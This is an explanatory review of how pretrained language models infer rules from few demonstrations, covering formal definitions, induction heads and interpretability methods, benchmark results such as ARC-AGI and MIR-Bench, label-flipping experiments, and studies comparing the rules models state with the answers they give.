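# Few-shot inductive reasoning in pretrained language models: what accuracy shows and what interpretability has explained

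## What few-shot inductive reasoning is and what an explanation of it must contain

Few-shot inductive reasoning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from a few input-output pairs in its prompt and give the matching output for a new input. It is a form of in-context learning, in which a model performs a task specified in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. The ability drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next piece of text.

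Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave language models prompts such as 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?, where each sum shown is one too high. A model that has picked up the extra step answers 7 rather than the ordinary sum, 6. All six models added the extra one at least some of the time, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses sentences with invented labels. The word *bar* follows a complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter, *foo* follows a sentence about a lovely evening with friends, and so on for a dozen lines. The last line is a new complaint with no label, and the model supplies *bar*. Nothing in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, links *foo* to pleasant evenings, so the connection has to come from the prompt.

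### The setting, and two questions about it

Each pair shown is a demonstration, and the new input at the end is the query. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, write the setting down formally. A task is a function $g$, the rule, which turns inputs into outputs. The prompt consists of $n$ demonstrations and a query:

$$p = ((x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n),\,x_{n+1}), \qquad y_i = g(x_i).$$

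The model, with weights $\theta$, gives every item $y$ in its vocabulary a probability $f_\theta(y \mid p)$ of coming next, and its answer is the likeliest one:

$$\hat y_{n+1} = \arg\max_{y} f_\theta(y \mid p).$$

The answer is right if it equals $g(x_{n+1})$. If the answer is longer than one vocabulary item, the model repeats the step. The prompt gives only the values of $g$ at $n$ points, without stating the rule, and $\theta$ is the same whether the pairs show faulty sums or countries and their capitals.

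Accuracy measures whether a model's output is right, but it cannot establish how the model computed that output from the demonstrations, because different computations often produce the same output. Ye, Jia and Ren guarded against a simple case of this in their accuracy tests. If 7 already appears as an answer in the demonstrations, a model may produce it by copying instead of adding one, so they excluded test sums whose answer had already appeared. This rules out copying an earlier answer, but not other computations that would also give the right output.

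### Why demonstrations never fix the rule

The demonstration 2→4 fits "add 2", "double" and "square". Adding 3→5 rules out doubling, which would give 6, and squaring, which would give 9. "Add 2" survives, but so does every function of the form

$$g_c(x) = x + 2 + c\,(x-2)(x-3),$$

because the last term vanishes at both 2 and 3. For the query 4 these functions give $6 + 2c$, which can be any number at all. Further demonstrations only lengthen the product. The "right" answer is therefore the answer under the rule that the experimenter had in mind, and a model finds it only if its preferences among rules resemble the experimenter's. Where those preferences come from is part of what needs explaining.

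*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi et al., 2024) presents a set of tasks built around this problem. In one task, the demonstrations *aaba*→*b* and *ggjg*→*j* fit both "give the third letter" and "give the odd one out". Most demonstrations in a prompt are ambiguous in this way, and exactly one, such as *kikk*→*k*, excludes the odd-one-out rule. The correct answer for the query *ooop* is therefore *o*, not the *p* that the odd-one-out rule would give. But *kikk*→*k* alone would also fit a rule that gives the first or fourth letter, so it must be compared with an ambiguous demonstration such as *aaba*→*b* to identify the third letter as the right one.

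### Rule, similarity or recognition

A model that answers correctly could have done so in at least three ways. It may infer a rule and then apply it, in which case an internal state represents "add one to the sum" and later steps carry out that operation on the query. It may predict from similar demonstrations without forming any rule, weighting each demonstration's label by how closely the demonstration resembles the query. Or it may recognise a task already familiar from pretraining, using the demonstrations only to identify which task it is.

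Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, tested whether models generalize by rule or by similarity. Each item has two features. The prompt gives AX and AW one label and BW another, and the model must then label BX, which is not in the prompt. The simplest rule uses only the first feature, so it gives BX the same label as BW. Similarity favours neither label, because BX shares one feature with BW and one with AX. Small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data split their answers evenly between the two labels. A language model with 70 billion parameters, tested on colour and shape words with nonsense labels, favoured the rule. A 7-billion-parameter model favoured it less, and a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly as similarity predicts.

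These models date from 2022, and the difference is one of degree. The test also classifies only outputs, so it cannot distinguish a rule about one feature from a similarity vote that gives nearly all its weight to that feature, since both would produce the same answers.

For recognition, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, offer an exact definition. A model merely recognises a task if its prediction depends on which inputs and which outputs appear, and not on how they pair up:

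$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i,y_i\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

A model can recognize sentiment classification from film reviews and the words *positive* and *negative*, even when half the labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues contrast this recognition with task learning, in which the model learns a new mapping from the example pairs. To isolate learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and chose a new assignment of labels to classes for every prompt, which has the same effect as using *foo* and *bar*.

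The line between recognition and learning is less firm than the formula suggests. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle arbitrary labels by relating the pattern to concepts from pretraining, which would make learning an advanced form of recognition. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab defends a similar view, that the prompt helps the model "locate" a concept it acquired in pretraining. The post also reports a result that this view doesn't easily explain. GPT-3 did almost perfectly on a made-up task that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports. The post tentatively suggests that pretraining teaches general operations, such as swapping and permuting, which the model can combine in new ways. That may well be true, but if any new task counts as a recombination of old parts, no result could be evidence against the recognition account. It is more useful to ask which parts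 the model uses and how it combines them.

A model can answer in a single forward pass or write out its reasoning first. A forward pass is one run of the prompt through all the model's layers, and it ends in one prediction of the next item. In the prompts above, the answer comes from the first pass after the query. A model that writes out its reasoning might propose "double", test it against 3→5, reject it and try "add 2". Each written word becomes input to the next pass, so the computation extends over hundreds of passes and stores intermediate results as text. Both methods count as in-context learning, but a high score with written reasoning is no evidence that the model could find the rule in a single pass. Similarly, a mechanism that researchers find in a single pass may be only a small part of the computation over many passes.

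### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this field are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, so if a late layer uses information about a demonstration, some earlier component must have written it to the stream.

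Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. At position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ up to $i$ it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query of a few-shot prompt.) In the account of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head then adds to the stream at $i$ the sum

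$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $W_O$ is a matrix that training has fixed. The softmax function makes the weights $a_{ij}$ positive and makes them add up to one. Queries and keys thus determine which positions a head draws on, and values determine what it brings back.

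Attention weights suggest that a single model may combine several of the strategies above. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the heads most associated with recognising a task attend more to the demonstrations' labels, while those most associated with learning a task attend more to the query.

A layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position without using information from other positions. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the small models they analyzed, and wrote that they had had much less success in understanding MLPs.

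After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues point out that because the stream is a sum, each head and each MLP adds its own contribution to every logit. A researcher can therefore measure how much any one component directly pushes the answer towards 7 or 6.

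### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism for using a prompt is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer transformers without MLPs. In the sequence *red seven blue four red*, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token. The residual stream at *seven* then contains information about *red*, and the stream at *four* contains information about *blue*. In the second layer, the induction head's query vector at the last position encodes *red*. Its key vectors come from the copied information, so the query matches the key at *seven*, the token that followed the earlier *red*. The value vector there encodes *seven* itself, so the head raises the logit of *seven*. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect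 on the output.

Induction heads are named by analogy with inductive reasoning: B followed A earlier, so B will probably follow A again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) identify these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence, and raise that token's logit. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

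Literal copying fails on both of the opening prompts. In the faulty sums, the last token is an equals sign, and the tokens after earlier equals signs are 3 and 5, so an induction head would promote 3 and 5. In the labelled sentences, the last token is an arrow, and both *foo* and *bar* have followed earlier arrows. Olsson and colleagues conjectured a looser kind of induction head that matches by similarity. Such a head could label a complaint correctly by matching it to an earlier complaint, and Gao and Gao describe the heads they found in roughly this way. The sums need more than copying, because the answer, 7, does not appear in the prompt.

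### Testing what a component does

Researchers test such proposals by interfering with a model as it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average over many prompts, to show what depends on it. Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. For example, researchers could take an activation from a run on correct sums (1+1=2, 2+2=4) and insert it into a run on the faulty ones. If the answer falls back from 7 to 6, the replaced activation carried something the extra step needs.

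Ferrando and colleagues warn that an intervention can push the model into states that never arise naturally, and that other components sometimes compensate for the damage. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's activations without changing them. A successful probe shows that the activations encode the property, but not whether the model uses it.

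### What a full explanation must supply

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks, which must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain and be open to refutation. Applying this standard to few-shot induction gives four requirements.

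An explanation has to state what the model extracts from each demonstration. From 2+2=5, the model might extract the answer 5, the difference between 5 and the expected 4, or only the fact that the prompt contains sums. These possibilities lead to different outputs on a new query, and knowing that an attention head attends to the 5 is not enough to tell which is correct.

An explanation must also state how the model combines what it extracts from each demonstration. In the *kikk* example, each demonstration might separately add support to every rule it fits, so that the third position ends up with the highest total. Or the model might use earlier demonstrations to interpret later ones. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, by blocking all information flow between demonstrations. The model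 kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on two others, capitalising words and naming capital cities. Evidently, the same account of how demonstrations combine doesn't hold for every task.

An explanation must also show how the model applies the rule to the query. Suppose someone finds an activation that stands for "add one". The explanation is still missing the components that take this activation and the sum 6 and produce 7. Gao and Gao describe a similar gap before their own work, when the parts were known but not what gets written at the labels, which heads read it, or how the result reaches the logits.

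Finally, the explanation must predict when the model will succeed and when it will fail on prompts not used to construct it. Studies are often designed in ways that leave few or no failures to examine. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues discarded every case the model got wrong, and Bakalova and colleagues chose tasks on which the model already scored between 88% and 100%. Both had sound reasons, since a mechanism is easier to trace when the model performs the task reliably, but an explanation based only on successes may reveal little about errors.

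Gao and Gao tested a quantitative prediction on new prompts. Using prompts with twelve demonstrations, they fitted a formula for how much attention certain heads pay to matching labels. With the same constants, the formula also fit prompts with one demonstration per class, but it failed on longer prompts. They investigated the failure and found that each head pays a roughly fixed total amount of attention to matching labels, so additional demonstrations divide that attention among more labels.

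## Accuracy tests: how often models give the right output, and what that leaves undecided

The best-known test of few-shot induction is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In its first two versions, a puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one more grid without a partner. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every enclosed shape or sliding the blocks down until they hit something. The model has to produce the missing partner cell by cell. Language models get the grids as rows of numbers.

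The strongest models now fail very few of these puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that the foundation behind the tests updates as new models appear, includes these scores from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
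| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | 84.5% | 49.3% | no score |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | 22.7% | 1.9% | no score |

The last column is for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Unlike the tests in the other columns, it has no demonstrations, so a perfect score reflects exploration and planning as much as induction.

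### How much of the work happens in writing

*Results* gives one score per model without the reasoning setting behind it. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a single model at three levels of reasoning effort, and its scores rose as it wrote more before answering. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 46.0% at the lowest level, 56.0% at the middle one and 61.4% at the highest. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, going from the lowest level to the highest raised its score by only five points, from 84% to 89%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes reasoning systems like this one from base models that answer in a single shot. The three models at the top of the table are almost certainly reasoning systems, so their scores don't show what they could do in one forward pass.

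Even a single-shot answer to an ARC puzzle takes many forward passes. A 20-by-20 grid has 400 cells, and when generating the last row, the model can use all the rows it has already produced. It could still be inferring the rule while it generates the grid.

Turning the reasoning off doesn't give a clean comparison either. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports scores for reasoning settings from "none" to "max". In its standard set-up, the model scored 62.7% at "max" and 35.2% at "none", but only 17.5% at "low". The model also writes notes to itself in this set-up and carries them from one turn to the next, so it can still store intermediate results at "none". With OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's state between turns, the model scored 96.7% at "none".

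### Two text benchmarks

*MIR-Bench* and *InductionBench* use numbers, lists and strings, so they are closer to the prompts in the previous section. Both date from early 2025, and their published results cover only models from that time. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year, so the scores below are probably a poor guide to how current models would perform.

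*MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 693 functions from introductory programming exercises. The researchers ran the functions to make new input-output pairs and gave the models between 4 and 2,048 pairs before each query. OpenAI's o1-mini did best but stayed below 70% accuracy, and most models, including GPT-4o, stayed below 40%. For most models, accuracy stopped rising at or before 256 pairs. To find out why, the researchers compared prompts full of new pairs with prompts that repeated the same 16. New pairs helped, so the models were combining information from many demonstrations, but the advantage shrank beyond 512 pairs. They attributed this to distraction.

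The two best models, o1-mini and o1-preview, reason at length before they answer, in text that the user doesn't see. The other models allow a cleaner test of the effect of written reasoning. Yan and colleagues forbade it in one version of the prompt and required it in another, using the 300 functions for which they expected extra demonstrations to help most. Most models did better without it, the reverse of the result on ARC, and the gap grew with the number of pairs. A written explanation may commit the model to a rule too early. Yan and colleagues propose instead that models can pick up a direct mapping from input to output more easily from examples than one with an explanation in the middle. They tested neither idea, but the result still means that a fair amount of induction doesn't depend on writing anything down. Writing a program and running it made little difference for most models.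 With 16 pairs, GPT-4o got 53% right that way and 52% when it gave the output itself.

Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, removed the ambiguity that normally comes with a finite set of demonstrations. Their functions rewrite strings one character at a time, and in the simplest class each output character depends only on the current input character and the $k-1$ before it. The prompt states the class, the value of $k$ and the alphabet. With $k=2$ and the letters *a* and *b*, six pairs then fix the function completely:

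$$a\to a,\quad b\to b,\quad aa\to aa,\quad ab\to ab,\quad bb\to bb,\quad ba\to bb.$$

The rule is "change *a* to *b* after a *b*". It is the only rule in the class that fits the data, so ambiguity cannot explain a model's failure.

All the models reasoned in writing and had to state the rules rather than answer a query. Hua and colleagues counted a success when the stated rules reproduced every pair in the prompt. With $k=4$, four letters and three rules, five of the six models never succeeded. The sixth, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 10% of the functions in two of the three classes and on 30% in the third, although it recovered between 63% and 73% of the individual rules. Its overall score was 5.69% in an average that gives the hardest settings by far the most weight, and 33.93% with logarithmic weights.

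These prompts are hardly few-shot, though. For $k=4$ and four letters, the smallest sufficient set in the simplest class has $4+16+64+256=340$ pairs, and Hua and colleagues supplied twice as many. By their count, there are $\binom{256}{3}$ possible sets of three rules, or about 2.8 million. When they added pairs to reach four or five times the minimum, success fell almost to zero, but it fell much less when they repeated the minimal set that many times. Extra pairs would not hurt an algorithm that eliminates rules one by one, so in their written reasoning the models either weren't using such an algorithm or made too many errors carrying it out.

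### Random, flipped and unrelated labels

Benchmarks use correct demonstrations. An older line of experiments spoils the demonstrations on purpose and looks at what happens to accuracy.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations. They replaced every label in the demonstrations with one drawn at random from the task's set of labels, so a positive film review might be labelled *negative*. Accuracy fell by only zero to five percentage points. It often fell further, by up to 16 points, when they replaced the labels with random English words or the inputs with sentences from unrelated news text. They concluded that the demonstrations mainly show the model which labels are available, what kind of text to expect and what format the answer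 should take.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2023) showed that large models do use the pairing of inputs and labels. The study gave models 16 demonstrations per class with the labels flipped, so that positive reviews were labelled *negative* and negative ones *positive*, and scored the answers against the true labels. Small models answered much as before, but large ones followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model derived from GPT-3, fell from 90% to 22.5%, when guessing would give 50%. Large models also did much better than small ones with unrelated labels such as *foo* and *bar*. Further training to follow instructions made models better at using unrelated labels but less likely to follow flipped ones.

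Pan and colleagues tested task recognition with random labels and task learning with arbitrary symbols, using 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, models scored well above chance, but larger models and more demonstrations hardly improved accuracy. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly, while large ones improved steadily with more demonstrations. The two abilities evidently grow at different rates, which fits the later finding, mentioned in the previous section, that they involve different attention heads.

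### Why random labels do little harm and flipped labels reverse the answer

A simple sum reconciles these results. Suppose a model has to choose between two labels, and let $S$ be its preference for the one that pretraining would suggest:

$$S = b + w\,(n_{\text{usual}} - n_{\text{flipped}}).$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the habit from pretraining, $w$ is the weight the model gives each demonstration, and the two counts are the numbers of demonstrations that follow the usual labelling and the opposite one. The model gives the usual answer whenever $S$ is positive.

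With 32 demonstrations and random labels, the two counts nearly cancel, typically differing by about $\sqrt{32}$, or six, in either direction. If all the labels are flipped, the difference is $-32$. So a model whose habit counts as much as, say, 15 demonstrations will mostly keep its usual answers under random labels and reverse them under flipped ones. In a small model, $w$ is so low that even 32 flipped demonstrations can't outweigh $b$. With *foo* and *bar* as labels, the model has no habit, so the answer depends on $w$ alone, and the model's other biases outweigh a weak $w$.

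Random labels can bring the sum $S$ much closer to zero without changing its sign, and a test that records only the final answer won't detect the change. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2024) examined the models' probabilities as well as their answers, and found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt. It also found that models have trouble completely overcoming their preferences from pretraining, which means that $b$ remains in the sum.

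None of this explains how a model arrives at $w$, which could come from a similarity vote or from a rule that gains support with each pair that fits it. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) mentions a proposal by Shi and colleagues (2024) that size matters because larger models process more features of the prompt. That may be right, but it concerns how much information a model uses and leaves the computation unexplained. For flipped labels in particular, explaining the computation requires tracing the model's internal components.

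The calculation also shouldn't be applied beyond two-way choices. Yan and colleagues included wrong outputs in their demonstrations too. With 64 pairs, accuracy dropped only slightly as long as fewer than one in eight was wrong, and it remained decent with three quarters wrong. Telling the models that some pairs were wrong generally made no difference. In a two-way choice, if three quarters of the pairs were wrong, most would fit the opposite labelling. When the output can be any number or list, the wrong outputs may not follow a common rule, so the 16 correct pairs may still be the largest group that a single rule fits. Recognizing familiar functions could also help. The pairs in *MIR-Bench* are new, but the functions come from public collections of programming exercises, and a model that has seen many programs for reversing a list could recognize that function from very few correct examples.

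### The order of the demonstrations

If a model simply added up evidence, as in the sum above, the order of the demonstrations would make no difference. The order also wouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner looking for a rule, because a rule that fits a set of pairs fits them in any order.

Some models' accuracy depends heavily on the order of the demonstrations. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that rearranging the same few demonstrations could move GPT-3's accuracy on a classification task from near chance to near the best results then known. This was partly because the model was biased towards labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by checking how the model labelled an empty input such as "N/A". Correcting for it raised accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points.

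When the correction fixes a wrong answer, the information needed for the right one was already in the model's output probabilities, but a bias toward whichever label came last outweighed it. A wrong answer therefore doesn't establish that the model failed to pick up the mapping.

The bias towards late labels doesn't fully explain why the order of demonstrations matters. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found strong order effects in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of every size they tried, and an order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. An account of how a particular model uses its demonstrations would therefore have to predict which orders are bad for that model. The size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

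### Memorised text and unfamiliar tokens

A model might also do well because its training data included the test or something close to it. Niu and colleagues cite estimates that between 1% and 45% of the material in widely used benchmarks also appears in training data. They also cite Golchin and colleagues (2024), who found that when demonstrations improve a model's accuracy, the improvement correlates closely with how much of the test data the model has memorised.

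Niu and colleagues built tasks that no training text could contain. They used Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes, with copies saved at intervals during training. In one task the model sees short strings of random tokens, each followed by the token from one fixed position:

*40 ids node* → *ids*; *Tim crane yes* → *crane*; *total mark Yolk* → ?

The answer is *mark*, the second token. In another task, the label depends on whether a certain token appears anywhere in a random string. Two other tasks do need knowledge from pretraining: translating common words, and answering questions about capitals after the prompt has swapped the capitals of two countries.

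The models could follow patterns made of random tokens, which counts against the view that in-context learning only repeats memorised text. But they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against a symbolic algorithm, by which they mean a procedure that treats every token alike. Such a procedure would apply the rule "copy the second token" in the same way whether that token was *the* or *Yolk*.

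The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Rare tokens appear less often in training, so the model's vectors for them may be poor. Even a procedure that treats all tokens alike would then make more mistakes on rare ones. The result rules out an exact algorithm operating on noise-free symbols, which hardly anyone expects to find in a trained network. It doesn't rule out a general copying operation with noisy inputs, which is roughly what an induction head does.

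The saved copies show how performance changed during training. The gap between common and rare tokens levelled off, but the gap between easier and harder versions of the same task usually remained. The ability grew gradually on complex tasks but seemed to appear suddenly on simple patterns, although Niu and colleagues caution that the copies may have been saved too far apart to show a gradual rise there.

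### Different computations with the same score

A high score does not show that the model found the rule and applied it, because different computations can give the same outputs, as the previous section noted, even when every query in the test is new. For example, a program that adds in ordinary decimal, and then adds 2 whenever the total is 8 or more, gets every sum of two single digits in base 8 right, although nothing in it represents base 8.

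Very different systems do well on ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write and test programs for transforming the grids, and a further step inspects the results and revises the candidate answers. The rule therefore exists as readable code. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the previous year's competition, describes networks with only seven million parameters and no pretraining that reach competitive scores. They improve their answers by adjusting their own weights, which is not in-context learning. A third kind of system is a pretrained model that reasons in text and then outputs the grid. Someone who saw only the finished grids could not reliably tell which kind of system had produced them.

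Accuracy tests can rule out some explanations of how a model does a task, if the test includes cases where the explanations predict different results. If models only recognised tasks they had learned in pretraining, they would perform at chance when the labels are arbitrary and change from prompt to prompt. Large models do much better than that. But each such test rules out one simple explanation and leaves many others, including mixed ones in which a model recognises part of a task and learns the rest from the prompt.

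A model's pattern of errors rules out more explanations of how it works than its total score does. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used an experiment that psychologists had already run on people. The learner sees small sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and has to work out which are "wudsy". The rule might be as simple as "blue" or as complex as "the same shape as a yellow object". The best existing models of human performance were Bayesian programs, which build logical formulas from parts such as *and*, *or* and *not* and score each formula against the examples. Loo and colleagues compared these programs with language models, some of which they had trained further for the purpose. The language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the Bayesian programs, but made qualitatively different predictions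 about which rules a learner would infer. The researchers conclude that the language models are unlikely to be carrying out the same Bayesian search in another form.

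## Asking the model to state the rule

The simplest way to find out what rule a model has picked up is to ask it. After a few sums with wrong answers, a model that answers 3+3 with 7 may also say, when asked, that each answer is one more than the ordinary sum. This explains the 7 only if it describes the computation that produced it. The model writes its explanation in later forward passes, which may work out a rule from the demonstrations afresh.

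A failure to state the rule doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned it, either. Loo and colleagues point out that people also learn rules they can't put into words. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), GPT-3 described its own classifications poorly after further training on them. The paper suggests, but didn't test, that the training may have only added a classifier on top of the final activations, where the model has no means of describing it.

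### A rule that fits the demonstrations but not the answers

Suppose a prompt contains the demonstrations [4,1,9]→1, [7,2,5]→2 and [8,3,6]→3. Asked for the rule, a model writes "return the number in the middle position", which fits all three. It then answers three new queries directly:

| Query | Output under the stated rule | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| [2,6,9] | 6 | 2 |
| [5,8,1] | 8 | 1 |
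| [1,4,7] | 4 | 1 |

In this invented case, the model's answers follow "return the smallest number", which fits the demonstrations as well as the stated rule does. A researcher who checks the stated rule only against the demonstrations would judge it correct. The query [9,2,5] wouldn't reveal the mismatch either, because both rules give 2.

Let $h$ be the stated rule, $g$ the rule the experimenter had in mind and $m(x)$ the model's answer to a query $x$. The stated rule is correct if $h=g$, and it agrees with the model's behaviour if $h(x)=m(x)$ on new queries. Here $h$ may well be correct, but it agrees with none of the model's answers. Most studies of stated rules measure whether $h=g$ and whether $m(x)=g(x)$, and compare the two scores.

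### Stating and predicting come apart

*An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) makes this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. In one task, the models saw five points on a line, such as 9→167 and 4→67, and had to give the output for a new input. Any two points determine the line. Here the slope is $(167-67)/(9-4)=20$ and the intercept is $67-80=-13$, so the output for 15 is 287. GPT-4 answered 30% of the queries correctly from the points alone and 96% when the prompt stated the function.

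GPT-4 could usually work out the function when asked. Its accuracy rose well above 30% when it first wrote five candidate functions and then used the one that scored best. When it answered directly, it evidently made little use of a rule it could state. For GPT-3.5, stating the right function and answering correctly from the points were almost uncorrelated (0.0013).

The same models also translated an invented language in which *lug* means "blue" and other words mean colours or repetitions. GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 model translated better with their own descriptions of the vocabulary than with the correct one, although their own contained mistakes. A description can therefore improve the answers even when it is partly wrong. In a third task, translating Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, the models' own grammar notes and word lists mostly didn't help, but there was a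 small positive correlation between stating word meanings correctly and translating well.

### Leaning on nearby demonstrations

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same demonstrations to test whether a model can state the rule and whether it can give the output for a new input. The rules transform lists of digits by adding, copying, swapping or overwriting entries, or by applying a linear function to them. One rule turns $[A,B,C]$ into $[B+C,\,B+C,\,C]$, so [3,4,7] becomes [11,11,7]. Other versions present the same rules as stories, Python functions or operations on strings.

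With five demonstrations and lists of three digits, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly in 41% of cases and gave the right output in 68%. Claude 3.5's figures were 44% and 79%, so in at least 35% of cases it answered correctly without stating the correct rule. Outputs were correct more often than stated rules in nearly every setting. The few exceptions included GPT-4 on lists of eight digits, with 46% for rules and 42% for outputs.

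Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain why models are more accurate at predicting outputs than at stating rules. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by corrupting one of three demonstrations, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 74% on rules and 77% on outputs. The tasks still aren't equally hard, because a rule with one mistake counts as wrong but can produce the right output for many queries.

Li and colleagues propose that models rely on demonstrations close to the query. They measure the distance between two lists by the largest difference at any position:

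$$d(x,x') = \max_k |x_k - x'_k|.$$

On lists of five digits, GPT-4o gave the right output in 66% of cases with random demonstrations. Its accuracy rose to 84% when every demonstration was within a distance of 1 of the query, and fell to 49% when every demonstration differed from the query by more than 1 at every position. When a model answered one query correctly, it usually got very similar lists right too, but its accuracy dropped as the lists became less similar to that query.

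This is good evidence that similarity matters, but copying the nearest output isn't enough. For the query [3,4,7], copying from the nearest demonstration, [3,3,7]→[10,10,7], gives [10,10,7], but the answer is [11,11,7]. The model has to adjust for the larger second digit. It could do so with a rule that holds only locally, such as "add 7 to the second digit and write the result twice". That rule works only when the last digit is 7, so it would produce the same pattern of local success. *MIRAGE* is therefore stronger evidence that models often don't use the intended rule than that they use no rule.

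### Proposing rules and applying them

A model that works by rules has to find a rule and then apply it. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested these steps separately. GPT-4 proposed up to five rules at a time, and an ordinary program ran each on the demonstrations and kept the one that fitted best. GPT-4 then saw the demonstrations that this rule got wrong and revised it, for up to three rounds.

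One of their datasets, MiniSCAN, tests translation of commands made of invented words. GPT-4 got 62% of individual queries right when it answered directly, but it never got every query in a task right. When the program applied GPT-4's rules, it got every query right in more than 80% of tasks. That share fell to almost zero when GPT-4 applied the same rules itself.

GPT-4 could thus write down rules that it couldn't carry out, although a later version applied linear functions with 96% accuracy. The later version probably did better because a linear function takes one multiplication and one addition, while the MiniSCAN rules have to be applied repeatedly to their own results.

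The proposed rules weren't always good either. GPT-4 tended to repair a failed rule by adding an exception instead of starting again. In one case it changed "remove the value 2" to "remove the value 6 if it is present, and otherwise remove the value 2". *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that a search over stated rules could match human performance, and that the main bottleneck was coming up with the right rule.

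### What newer models state

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to state a rule along with each answer. The 480 puzzles resemble those in ARC but use simpler ideas, such as "above and below". OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of them when it received the grids as numbers and could use Python, while people who saw the grids as pictures solved 73%.

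For all three models, the stated rule described the model's own grid in over 90% of the cases that could be judged, whether or not the grid was right. $h(x)$ and $m(x)$ therefore agreed much more closely than the older results suggest, although each rule was tested on only one query.

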